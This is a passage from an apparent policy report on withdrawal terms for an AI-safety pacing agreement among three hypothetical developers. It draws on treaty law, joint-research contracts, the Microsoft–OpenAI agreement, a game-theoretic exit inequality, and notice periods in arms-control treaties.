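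In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far supposed safety tests overlap with general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They derived the score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single dimension along which the models differ most. That dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their rankings on various safety tests, with a correlation of 100% meaning identical rankings.

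Two popular tests of alignment with human preferences tracked capability closely. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. The two alignment tests had almost the same correlations with the computing power used in training, at 79.8% and 61.5%. So a developer could probably have improved its "alignment" score just by training a larger model, which is the sort of misrepresentation the paper's title refers to.

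The figures are now mainly of historical interest. The chat models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to models such as Llama 3 70B, all far weaker than the best current ones. In such a mixed group, small models do worse at nearly everything, which pushes the correlations up. The figures also do not show that human-feedback training adds capability, since the MT-Bench correlation was 64.2% even for base models, which developers have not yet trained to behave as chat assistants. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that an outsider could not tell from a higher preference score whether a developer had made its model safer or simply more capable.

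One reply is that alignment differs from capability because it concerns how readily people can direct a model towards a goal, not how much the model can do. Ren and colleagues think many such distinctions disappear when measured. That seems a fair criticism of the tests they examined, but a distinction can be real even if two tests from that period failed to capture it. They also cite methods that made models markedly more robust, meaning harder to trick or derail, without necessarily raising general capability. Negotiators could therefore separate some safety work from capability work, but probably not by what it is called. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which safety tests would be independent of capability, and recommended that designers of new tests report how closely the scores correlate with it.

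Capability testing similarly overlaps with product development. To find out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, testers have to get the best performance out of it. They improve the prompts, give the model tools, let it work for longer and sometimes train it further on the task. If they stop too early, they may pass a dangerous model as safe. They finish with a list of things that make the model better at long technical jobs, and much of that list applies to ordinary products. The test itself is also useful to a developer, because hard problems with reliable answers are good for training and comparing models.

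A dangerous-capability score can help sell a model. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* lists the results OpenAI offered in support of GPT-6 Astra at its launch in September 2026. They included mathematics and puzzle tests and a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a set of problems in exploiting software. A safety tester might treat that score as a warning, but it could also persuade a company to buy the model to find holes in its own software.

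For these reasons, the test results that Alder and Birch sent to Cedar as safety information were probably useful for more than safety. For example, if Alder reports that its model failed a hacking test until testers gave it a particular set of tools, Cedar learns which tools to build.

A rule that lets Cedar keep only safety work would give it an incentive to describe its human-feedback data as safety work, which would be partly true. A stricter rule might make Cedar give up the data because they also improve the model. Cedar's next model would then get less training in refusing dangerous requests, so Alder and Birch would have made Cedar more dangerous.

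### What the law preserves by default

If Alder, Birch and Cedar were countries, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply. A state that withdraws from a treaty among several states no longer has to perform it once the withdrawal takes effect. But the withdrawal does not affect "any right, obligation or legal situation" that the parties had already created by carrying out the treaty (English text printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1987).

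Article 70 protects both sides. If Cedar owed the others its month-11 test results, it would still have to send them after leaving. If the treaty had given Cedar a share in a jointly built laboratory, Cedar would keep the share. The article probably does less for the month-9 model than it first appears to, because Cedar trained that model on its own chips and its claim to the model never came from the treaty. Article 70 doesn't create a claim to the model, but it also gives the other parties no ground for taking it.

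Birch's reports are a harder case. The treaty gave Cedar the right to receive them. One could argue either that Cedar acquired a lasting right to use each report when it arrived, or that using the reports was part of a cooperation that ended when Cedar left. Negotiators can settle the question in advance, because Article 70 applies only if the treaty does not provide otherwise and the parties do not agree otherwise.

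The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) does not bind the three, however, because they are companies. Article 3 preserves the legal force of certain international agreements outside the convention's scope, such as those between a state and another subject of international law, but a contract between companies would not normally count as one of these. National contract law would apply instead, and the outcome would depend mostly on the wording of the agreement.

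Contracts for joint research usually distinguish background, the knowledge each party brings in, from foreground, the knowledge the parties create during the project. Each party normally keeps its background and lets the others use it only for the project. The contract assigns foreground either to the party that did the work or to all the parties jointly. Joint ownership can benefit a party that leaves, because US patent law lets each co-owner use a shared invention without asking or paying the others, unless they have agreed otherwise.

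Under terms like these, the algorithms Cedar had when it joined are its own background. Birch's earlier research is Birch's background, and Cedar's permission to use it would probably end when Cedar leaves. If the three developers had written a set of safety tests together, Cedar would co-own the tests and could keep using them. The month-9 model doesn't fit well as either background or joint work. The developers signed the agreement to limit training, and Cedar built the model alone for its own business, so a court might well treat it as outside the joint work. A pacing agreement that copied the standard terms for joint research could therefore fail to cover the model, which is the most important asset.

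Some confidentiality agreements in the technology industry also contain a "residuals" term, which lets staff who have seen the other party's confidential information keep using the ideas they remember without notes. Such terms commonly exclude anything a person memorised on purpose, and they usually grant no licence to patents or copyrights. They spare the parties arguments over whether an engineer thought of something or recalled it. A residuals term would suit Cedar well, because its engineers could delete Alder's twenty-page account of the failed training run and still use the one-sentence explanation they remember.

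Without a residuals term, Cedar's engineers might still have to keep Alder's information confidential, depending on how long that duty lasts under the agreement. But Alder would struggle to prove that they had used it. If Cedar's next training run avoids the mistake Alder reported, its engineers may have remembered the report, found the problem in their own experiments or read about it in a public paper, and the finished model would look the same in each case.

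Drafters of older residuals terms had no reason to consider what an AI model might retain. If Cedar had trained one of its own models on the incident reports, the model could reproduce details that no engineer remembers, long after Cedar had deleted the originals. A term about what "employees" retain in "unaided memory" should not cover those details, but a looser term about what a company's "personnel and systems" retain might.

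### The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI have already signed a contract that gives finished models and research methods separate end dates. It is a commercial agreement, and Microsoft obtained its rights as an investor. In October 2025, its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, or roughly 27% of the company. The two companies signed a new version of their agreement that month, and OpenAI (2025) summarised the main terms:

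- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. They cover models that come after AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research run until an independent expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. "Research" means the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop models and systems.
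- Models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research count as research. Otherwise, model weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models do not, so Microsoft keeps its rights to these after its research rights end.
- Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with others. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared it, compute thresholds apply to the resulting models. OpenAI described these thresholds as much larger than the systems behind the leading models of the time.

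The shorter period for methods makes sense if OpenAI was worried about Microsoft as a future competitor. A finished model loses much of its value within a year or two, whereas the methods help their holder build the next one. Safety negotiators would have similar reasons to treat methods more strictly than weights, but methods would also be much harder to monitor.

The companies changed the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same technology to Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company planned to "fully exploit" its access, according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New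 OpenAI Deal*.

The role of AGI in the contract has also changed several times. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and named Microsoft as its preferred partner. For years, Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had privately defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. The October 2025 version of the contract handed verification of AGI to an expert panel. Under it, Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products after AGI but would still have lost its exclusivity and its access to research.

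The AGI trigger now seems to be gone. Willison infers this from the new wording on payments, and the Emirati news agency's *Microsoft, OpenAI rewrite partnership* (WAM, 2026) reports that the amendment eliminates the clause. Tech Trenches, citing Axios, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". OpenAI's April announcement does not mention research methods. If the trigger is gone and the companies kept the other end date, Microsoft's research rights now run through 2030, but they may have changed that date too.

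Microsoft and OpenAI had lawyers, money and strong reasons to define AGI clearly, but they still replaced a profit figure with an expert panel and then apparently gave up on the milestone. Safety agreements often depend on similar milestones, such as the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to train further. If Cedar's right to use shared material ended when "any party develops a dangerous model", Alder, Birch and Cedar could argue for months over whether that had happened. Ending the right at month 18 instead would leave them little to dispute.

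An end date for research rights does not solve the problem of know-how, though. If Microsoft's rights end after 2030, its engineers may by then have spent years working with OpenAI's confidential methods. Neither of OpenAI's announcements covers whether they may keep using what they remember.

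## When leaving pays

Cedar keeps its month-9 model no matter when it leaves, so its decision to leave depends on how much the model is worth outside the agreement and how much membership is worth. The example below compares the two using numbers invented for this report. It is not a result from the literature.

### An inequality for exit

Suppose for now that the pacing agreement has no end date and collapses if Cedar leaves. Time runs in quarters.

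- c is Cedar's payoff per quarter inside the agreement, including any value it places on a safer industry.
- p is its payoff per quarter with no agreement.
- a is the extra gain per quarter from using retained capabilities while Cedar is ahead of its rivals.
- r is the share of those capabilities that Cedar retains, from 0 to 1.
- L is Cedar's lead over its rivals, in quarters.
- n is the notice it must give, in quarters. The agreement still binds Cedar during this time.
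- d is the discount factor, or what a payoff next quarter is worth relative to the same payoff now.
- F is a sum that Cedar forfeits when its exit takes effect.

Staying is at least as good as leaving when

c − p ≥ r·a·(1 − d^(L−n)) − (1 − d)·F

where L − n counts as zero if the notice is longer than the lead.

The left side is what the agreement is worth to Cedar each quarter. If Cedar receives that amount forever, its present value is (c − p)/(1 − d). The gain from leaving lasts only as long as the lead, so its present value is r·a·(1 − d^(L−n))/(1 − d), minus the forfeit. Multiplying everything by 1 − d gives the inequality.

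If c − p = 1, a = 5, d = 0.9 and L = 4, with full retention, no notice and no forfeit, Cedar's lead is worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65, or about 17.2. Staying is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, so Cedar gains about 7.2 by leaving. The corresponding sides of the inequality are 1 for staying and 1.72 for leaving.

Any of three changes would make Cedar stay. Requiring two quarters' notice would halve its lead and cut the gain term to 0.95. Letting it keep only half its capabilities would cut the term to 0.86. A forfeit of about 7.2 would cancel the gain.

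These results depend heavily on the inputs. With d = 0.9, Cedar values a payoff a year away at about two-thirds of its present worth. A more patient Cedar, with d = 0.95, would have a gain term of 0.93 and would stay in the agreement even on the most generous exit terms. A shorter lead also lowers the gain term. It is only 0.5 for a lead of one quarter, which is closer to the gaps Amodei describes between US companies. Finke assumes that US models are about seven months ahead of China's, and a lead of that length would give 1.09, so leaving would be slightly better than staying. The payoffs are invented, but they illustrate why an agreement might hold among evenly matched companies and fail once one of them pulls ahead.

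An end date makes leaving more attractive. Cedar's actual agreement runs for 18 months, and Cedar leaves after 12. If all three developers would be free on equal terms at month 18, staying for the last two quarters is worth 1.9, compared with 17.2 for leaving. With half retention, which was enough to keep Cedar in an open-ended agreement, leaving would still be worth 8.6, more than staying.

Real people may respond less to such calculations than the inequality implies. In *At-Will Relationships*, Wilson and Wu ran a laboratory experiment in which partners in a repeated prisoners' dilemma could walk away. The amount both partners would get for leaving had little effect on cooperation rates. This is some evidence against treating p as decisive, though a company with shareholders and a finished model is in a rather different position from a participant in an experiment.

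### Notice deters only if rivals catch up

The calculation for two quarters' notice assumes that Alder and Birch catch up enough to shorten Cedar's four-quarter lead by one quarter for each quarter of notice. If they make no progress, Cedar still has its full lead when the notice ends. It has earned its usual payoff in the meantime and faces the same choice as before, so the gain term is 1.72 however long the notice lasts. Waiting two quarters reduces the present value of leaving from 7.2 to 5.8, but Cedar still gains by leaving.

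*I am leaving EU* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model. A member of a political union receives benefits that fluctuate at random, and it can leave permanently at any time. In this model, a notice period makes the right to leave less valuable but, unlike an exit penalty, does not change how bad membership must become before the member leaves. Notice does not deter leaving because the model has no rivals who catch up during the notice period.

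They also find that a rational member puts up with some losses before leaving, because it cannot come back and things may improve. The more its benefits fluctuate, the longer it waits. AI developers face much uncertainty, so they may be slower to leave than the simple inequality implies. But a developer with a lead also has a reason to hurry, since the lead may disappear while it waits.

Two quarters' notice may not be enough if Alder and Birch catch up slowly. If they shorten Cedar's lead by only half a quarter each quarter, Cedar is still three quarters ahead when the notice period ends, with a gain term of 1.36. Making Cedar stay would take almost four quarters' notice. Cedar could also extend its lead by using the notice period to order chips and prepare its next training run. Finke raises a similar worry about agreements with a fixed end date, because developers that expect no renewal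 could use the final months to prepare.

Alder and Birch also need permission to catch up. If the cap still applies to them during Cedar's notice period, they can plan a larger training run but cannot start it. The agreement could release them as soon as Cedar gives notice, which would make the notice period a better deterrent to leaving. But if Cedar left anyway, the race would begin when it gave notice instead of two quarters later.

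### How large a forfeit can be

A forfeit works whether or not rivals catch up. Huysmans and Crombez calculate how large it should be so that a member leaves only when its exit benefits the members as a whole. The forfeit should equal the benefits the remaining member loses plus that member's one-off costs from the separation, so that the departing member has to weigh the harm it does to the other.

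If Cedar's exit would cost Alder and Birch 9 in total, a forfeit of 9 would keep Cedar in. If it would cost them only 4, Cedar would pay a forfeit of 4, leave, and still come out 3.2 ahead. Leaving would then be efficient for the three companies, but a safety agreement exists largely to protect people outside it. A forfeit based only on the companies' losses would be too small if Cedar's exit also made a catastrophe more likely.

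The forfeit also has an upper limit. Huysmans and Crombez point out that a member will ignore the exit clause if it loses less by breaking the agreement than by following it. For a developer, that probably means quietly not complying. If Cedar expects to lose 3 in reputation by breaking the rules, it won't voluntarily pay 7.2. To collect the full forfeit, the other developers would need to hold the money beforehand, for example as a deposit.

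There is little direct evidence on whether exit penalties work. LSE's *Lessons from Article 50* (2019) notes that some federations have exit clauses but none specifies a penalty. The nearest historical case is the Latin Monetary Union, a currency union that Belgium, France, Italy and Switzerland formed in 1865. By 1885, silver had lost much of its value against gold, and from that year a country that left had to buy back its silver from the other members' banks. No member left until Switzerland did in 1926. Huysmans and Crombez suggest that the clause may have helped keep members in, but one case is not enough to establish this.

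### Paying to break a rule temporarily

An escape clause lets a party break a rule for a while, usually at a cost, without leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a formal model to explain why trade agreements nearly always have one. In the model, two governments have agreed to keep trade barriers low. In each period, a random shock changes how hard domestic companies press their government for protection.

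Without an escape clause, each government cooperates only because the other would otherwise retaliate forever. This works if the discount factor is greater than B/(P − N + B), where B is the largest gain a government could get from cheating once, P is its average payoff per period from cooperation, and N is its average payoff per period after cooperation ends. If P exceeds N by 1 and B is 9, the discount factor must exceed 0.9. One shock that makes cheating tempting enough can therefore end an agreement that both sides would prefer to keep.

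With an escape clause, a government under severe pressure raises its trade barriers, pays a visible penalty and returns to the agreement in the next period. The other government tolerates this because it may need the clause itself. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a government under enough pressure abandons the agreement. A government that cares less about the future will tolerate only a smaller penalty. In the model, nobody has to force a government to pay, because paying preserves its standing as a cooperator. An institution only has to check that the government has paid and tell the others.

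Rosendorff and Milner did not test the model statistically. They point to patterns that fit it, such as the heavy use of escape mechanisms by democracies, whose leaders may be more exposed to sudden political pressure.

A safety agreement could use a similar clause for cases such as an outside developer overtaking its members. A government can lower a tariff again, but a developer that trains a model under the clause still has it after returning to the cap. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar allow any member to train one model above the cap for a fee, and Cedar would get the same 17.2 from that model. No fee would keep Cedar under the cap. If the fee is less than 10, Cedar does best by paying it and keeping both the model and its membership, which is worth 10. If the fee is more than 10, Cedar does better by leaving for good.

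But if Cedar could keep only half of the gain, whether it returned or left, a fee above 8.6 would make the escape unprofitable. Leaving for good would bring 8.6, less than the 10 from staying. An escape clause for AI developers therefore probably needs a rule on what happens to the models they train while using it.

### Joining and staying

Terms strict enough to keep a developer in an agreement may also deter it from signing. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes the same problem for states. An exit clause lets a state leave easily if the treaty turns out badly, which encourages more states to join and may let them agree to deeper commitments. But easy exit also tempts members to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. If exit is too restricted, states may never reach agreement, or they may join and then violate the treaty when compliance becomes more burdensome.

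Suppose Cedar has not signed yet and thinks two futures are equally likely. In the good future, the payoffs are the same as in the original example. In the bad future, an outside developer overtakes all the members, so Cedar has no lead to exploit, and each quarter under the cap is worth 2 less to it than a quarter with no agreement. Cedar learns which future it is in just after signing. The table shows its payoff relative to never having had an agreement.

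| Exit terms | Good future | Bad future | Average | What Cedar does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 10 | −20 | −5 | Refuses to sign |
| Free exit, full retention | 17.2 | 0 | 8.6 | Signs, then leaves in either future |
| Forfeit of 8 | 10 | −8 | 1 | Signs, leaves only in the bad future |
| Forfeit of 12 | 10 | −12 | −1 | Refuses to sign |
| Half retention, no forfeit | 10 | 0 | 5 | Signs, leaves only in the bad future |

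A forfeit between about 7.2 and 10 is large enough to keep Cedar in the agreement when things go well, but small enough that Cedar still signs. Limiting retention works better in this example because it takes nothing from Cedar in the bad future, when Cedar has no lead to lose. That advantage depends on how the rule is drafted. If the rule also took work that Cedar had done alone and needed to compete with the outsider, Cedar would lose something by leaving in the bad future too, and it would refuse to sign if that loss were above 10.

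This is the best argument against strict retention limits. Developers cannot know what they will have built by the time they want to leave, and because of the attribution problem, a broad rule could make them give up far more than they gained from the agreement. Their views on AI risk also change quickly. Finke expects that states will therefore prefer agreements that leave a plausible way out, and thinks that a state with too little freedom is more likely to violate the agreement. Companies seem to want the same flexibility, judging by the clauses on less careful rivals that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote into their own policies.

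Forbidding exit does not reliably keep members in. Helfer describes states that left organisations whose rules gave them no right to do so, as Indonesia did with the United Nations in 1965. They later returned and accepted the fiction that they had only stopped participating for a while.

The argument against lenient terms is that letting members freely keep capabilities when they leave makes an agreement less valuable to everyone else. Cedar's average payoff of 8.6 in the table assumes that Alder and Birch sign and keep to the cap. If they expect Cedar to leave as soon as it has a lead, they may not sign, or may sign and prepare to leave first. They might send vague incident reports and keep a larger training run ready to start. Helfer argues that, in general, members who fear sudden exits have less reason to invest in complying. A developer deciding whether to join therefore has to consider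 its rivals' exit terms as well as its own.

Evidence from treaties gives some support to this reply. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, used data on 619 environmental agreements, mainly from 2004 to 2014. They found that states were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. A long notice period restricts a state's own exit but also protects the state from a sudden exit by others.

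*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examines 86 international agreements. According to Peacock and colleagues' summary of the results, longer notice periods were more common where members had stronger incentives to defect. This suggests that negotiators try to protect members from opportunistic exits, though it does not show that the longer periods prevented any.

Neither study shows whether AI developers would accept limits on retention. Peacock and colleagues observe that agreeing to 24 months' notice instead of 12 adds little to a state's burden, but agreeing to give up a model that cost billions of dollars is a much larger commitment. They also found that states were more likely to sign an agreement if they had signed others with a similar withdrawal clause. If companies behave the same way, negotiators may have more success with retention terms adapted from joint research contracts,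 which developers' lawyers already know, than with new ones.

### Pauses and the power to threaten exit

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a coordinated-pausing scheme that applies directly to developers. When one developer pauses after a failed test, the others pause too. A developer loses less from a shared pause than from pausing alone, because its competitors are less likely to overtake it. The scheme raises c in the inequality.

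The scheme also requires restraint when leaving is likely to be most tempting. The first developer to fail a test may well have the most capable model, so both a and L could be unusually high. If that developer resumes work while the others remain paused, its lead lasts even longer. With full retention, the gain term approaches a as L grows without limit. In the example, a is 5, while Cedar gets 1 from staying. The others therefore need to be able to resume work when someone leaves, even though the scheme is meant to prevent a general return to training.

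Under the purely voluntary version, a developer can leave without notice, forfeit nothing and keep all the capabilities it built under the agreement. Only its reputation and the value it places on the scheme would keep it in the agreement. A contract with a shared auditor could include stricter terms, though it would also bring more of the antitrust risk that Felstead describes.

Retention can affect an agreement even if nobody leaves. Because Cedar would gain 7.2 by leaving on the original terms, it can demand concessions worth up to that amount for staying, such as a higher cap for itself. According to Helfer, the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press them to change, then rejoined once they had. Huysmans and Crombez conclude that the less a member loses by leaving, the more the others must concede to keep it. In a safety agreement,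 those concessions would probably be weaker limits.

A leading developer can also bargain for easy exit before it signs. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) analyses the concessions states make to reach agreement with a rising power to explain why weak agreements often become more constraining over time. Developers could likewise start with lenient exit terms and tighten them later, but the leading developer could build a great deal under the lenient terms and leave before the stricter ones took effect.

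## Notice periods

A notice period is the time between a party's announcement that it is leaving and the end of its duties. Whether a notice period keeps Cedar in the agreement depends on how quickly Alder and Birch can catch up. Notice helps them even if Cedar leaves, because they learn in advance when Cedar's duties end, and the cap still applies to Cedar until then.

Company commitments have almost no rules on notice periods. A signatory can leave the EU code of practice at any time, and California's SB 53 lets a developer change its framework before publishing the change. Nearly all experience with notice periods therefore comes from treaties between countries.

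### What the others can do with the time

If the pacing agreement requires three months' notice, Cedar must announce its exit at the end of month 9, just as it finishes its new model, to leave at the end of month 12. During those three months, Cedar still cannot train anything above the cap. Birch can use the time to strengthen its own model, which Cedar's staff know how to attack, and Alder can reserve chips. A government that had relied on the agreement can start drafting a rule.

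The parties can also negotiate during the notice period. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and reversed its decision before the notice ran out, as Finke notes, though it announced its withdrawal again in 2003. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers, required all the parties to meet in conference within a year of any notice, according to the text at the National Library of New Zealand.

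Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty at the end of 1934. According to a statement from the time, reproduced by ibiblio, the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936, and the other nations had two years to consider what would follow. The treaty still ended on schedule. Time reported that the whole world had long expected Japan's decision. Talks during a notice period are unlikely to change the mind of a party that has planned its exit for years.

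The notice period may be the inspectors' last chance to record what the departing party holds. For Cedar, the record should cover its models, its chips, any training runs in progress and the documents it has received from the other parties. If Cedar later has to return or delete something that isn't in the record, Alder and Birch will have trouble proving that Cedar ever had it. The auditor should make the record at the start of the notice period, before Cedar has had time to move files.

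Keeping the record up to date from the day the agreement begins would be better still. New START did this for nuclear weapons. Under the text in "The World and Japan" Database (2010), each side declared its missiles, launchers and bombers in a shared database and notified the other of changes, and inspectors visited bases to check the declarations. An auditor with a list like that would only have to check what had changed since the last visit.

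### What must stay in force

A notice period does little good if the other duties lapse when a party announces its exit. If one side had withdrawn from New START, the treaty would have ended three months after the other received notice. The withdrawal article suspended no duties in the meantime, so inspections would have continued, as would the bans on hiding weapons from satellites and transferring them to third countries.

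A safety agreement needs similar rules. Cedar's auditor must keep its access, and Cedar must not move training to a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about. Cedar also must not send model weights to a company outside the agreement, because that company could improve the model and Cedar could collect the new version after leaving.

Shared information is a harder problem. If Alder and Birch keep sending Cedar their test results, Cedar collects another three months of material just before it becomes an unrestricted competitor. If they stop, Cedar can argue that they have broken the agreement and that it no longer has to comply either. One solution is for the agreement to say that once a developer gives notice, the others send their reports only to the auditor, who passes on urgent safety warnings. Cedar would still report in full.

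Inspections also have to be fast compared with the notice period. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If the executive council orders an inspection of a suspected site, the state must grant access within 24 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for the explanation. Scher and colleagues chose shorter deadlines because digital developments can spread quickly.

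However, under their draft the council can order such an inspection only by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China. If either gave notice, it could apparently veto inspections of its own suspected sites for the whole notice period, although continuous monitoring of its declared data centres would go on. An agreement among companies could avoid this problem by removing a developer's vote on inspections once it gives notice.

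### Notice in eight treaties

Arms-control treaties often require little notice of withdrawal. Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* requires three months (UNODA). Finke gives six, which is wrong. The Biological Weapons Convention also requires three months (Gesetzblatt der DDR 1972), and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *CWC Treaty, Article XVI*).

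The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required six months' notice of withdrawal (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972). The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1968). Finke gives the notice period for the Paris Agreement, and the National Library of New Zealand gives the one for the Washington treaty.

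| Treaty | Notice | Other rules on timing | Must a party give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | None | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | None | Yes |
| New START (expired) | 3 months | Notice ran from receipt | Yes |
| ABM Treaty (ended) | 6 months | None | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | Notice runs from receipt; none allowed in the treaty's first year | No |
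| Paris Agreement | 1 year | No notice allowed in the first three years | No |
| Washington Naval Treaty (ended) | 2 years | Could not end before 31 December 1936 | No |

The five treaties with the shortest periods require a party to explain which extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The other three let a party leave without giving a reason but make it wait at least a year. Negotiators may have thought of exits under the first five as emergency measures, which would explain the shorter notice. But eight treaties are too few to establish a pattern, and Finke describes an exception, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which requires both a statement of reasons and 12 months' notice.

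A three-month notice period was less risky for missiles than it would be for AI because missiles have a longer breakout time, which is the time a party needs after leaving to gain the capability the agreement had prevented. The other parties' total warning is the notice period plus the breakout time. A country with no weapons programme may need years to build an arsenal after leaving a nuclear treaty, so most of the warning comes after it has left. A developer that already has the chips, data and staff for a larger training run could start one the day its withdrawal takes effect and finish within months.

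### How Finke arrives at four months

Finke recommends a notice period of four months for the compute cap he considers between the NATO members and China. The agreement would last five years, with a possible two-year extension. He derives the notice period from a scenario in which a member would have good reason to leave:

1. A country outside the agreement, until then far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap. It starts building a data centre for them.
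2. Once the data centre is ready, the country will be roughly level with the leading members. They should be free to move ahead before then.
3. Finke assumes that the cap is about what a single US data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The time available is therefore the time it takes to build one such data centre.
4. The fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed so far took around four. Finke uses the shorter time.

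He then compares the result with precedent. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, so roughly seven in ten had longer ones. Four months would therefore not be unusual, but the comparison doesn't show whether it suits AI.

Finke assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power, and that build times will stay the same. He acknowledges that either assumption could be wrong. Large-scale chip monitoring might let members detect this growth early, in which case they could accept a longer notice period. Build times could also fall, especially if the agreement restricted smaller data centres, which are easier to build.

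The result depends heavily on the level of the cap. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which many near-frontier models had already passed in 2025. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a thousand of them could complete a run of that size in about 29 days. An outsider could probably fit a thousand chips into an existing building, so under that cap Finke's method would give a period much shorter than four months.

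Four months is also only a rough estimate of how long a member can safely wait. If members notice the building site two months late, the outsider's data centre will be ready two months before they are free of the agreement. But the outsider still has to train a model after that, which gives the members some extra time.

Finke calculates the danger to the departing member, not how much notice the remaining members need. If China gained a month on the United States in every month of notice, the seven-month US lead he assumes would still be three months after four months' notice. Under the exit inequality, that may be too little to keep a leading country in the agreement.

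### Why the other draft requires twelve

Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice because they treat the departing state as the danger. During those months, the state must cooperate with inspectors to certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI systems after leaving. This takes time and includes giving up or disabling its large chip clusters. They cite the Outer Space Treaty's one-year notice period as a precedent, but say the duties during notice go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

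In Finke's scenario, a 12-month notice period could be disastrous for a member. The outsider might finish its data centre in month 4 and train without restriction for the next eight months while the cap still applied to the member. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force against any country that tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. If this stopped the outsider, no member would need to leave quickly to defend itself.

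The choice between four and 12 months therefore depends mainly on whether members can control outsiders. Finke assumes they cannot, and would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. His assumption is more realistic for an agreement among a few companies. Alder, Birch and Cedar cannot stop a fourth developer, so a very long notice period could leave all three unable to respond to it.

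### Notice measured in AI progress

AI technology changes more during a month of notice than technology did in most of the fields these treaties regulate. One way to estimate the change is with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(n/D) during n months of notice.

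Estimates of the doubling time D vary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put it at roughly four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019.

| Notice | Growth if the horizon doubles every 196 days | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
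| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 2.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 8.0 times | 17 times |

At Anthropic's rate, if the best models can complete an eight-hour task when Cedar gives notice, they can complete a task of about 13 hours three months later. After 12 months, they can complete a 64-hour task, which is more than a week and a half of a person's work.

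The 89-day figure is probably somewhat too fast, because METR corrected its method in March 2026 and this lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires models to succeed 80% of the time, and that estimate supports the middle column. But METR also said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it had just put one model at 16 hours or more. Newer figures for the strongest models are therefore weak evidence about whether the trend has continued.

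The measure is also only a rough guide to danger. A model that can work on its own for twice as long might be no more dangerous, or it might have just become able to carry out a whole cyberattack unaided. The trend also describes developers working without a pacing agreement, so while the cap still applies to Cedar, its own models should improve more slowly than the table implies. The table is a better guide to what an outsider might achieve while Cedar waits.

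When AI progresses quickly, a long notice period sets the departing developer back more, but a short one may still not give the others enough time. Auditors still take as long to count chips, and legislatures still take as long to write rules, though AI tools may eventually speed up some of this work. Negotiators should not assume that three months' notice will be enough just because three months is a long time in AI.

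### How leavers get around notice

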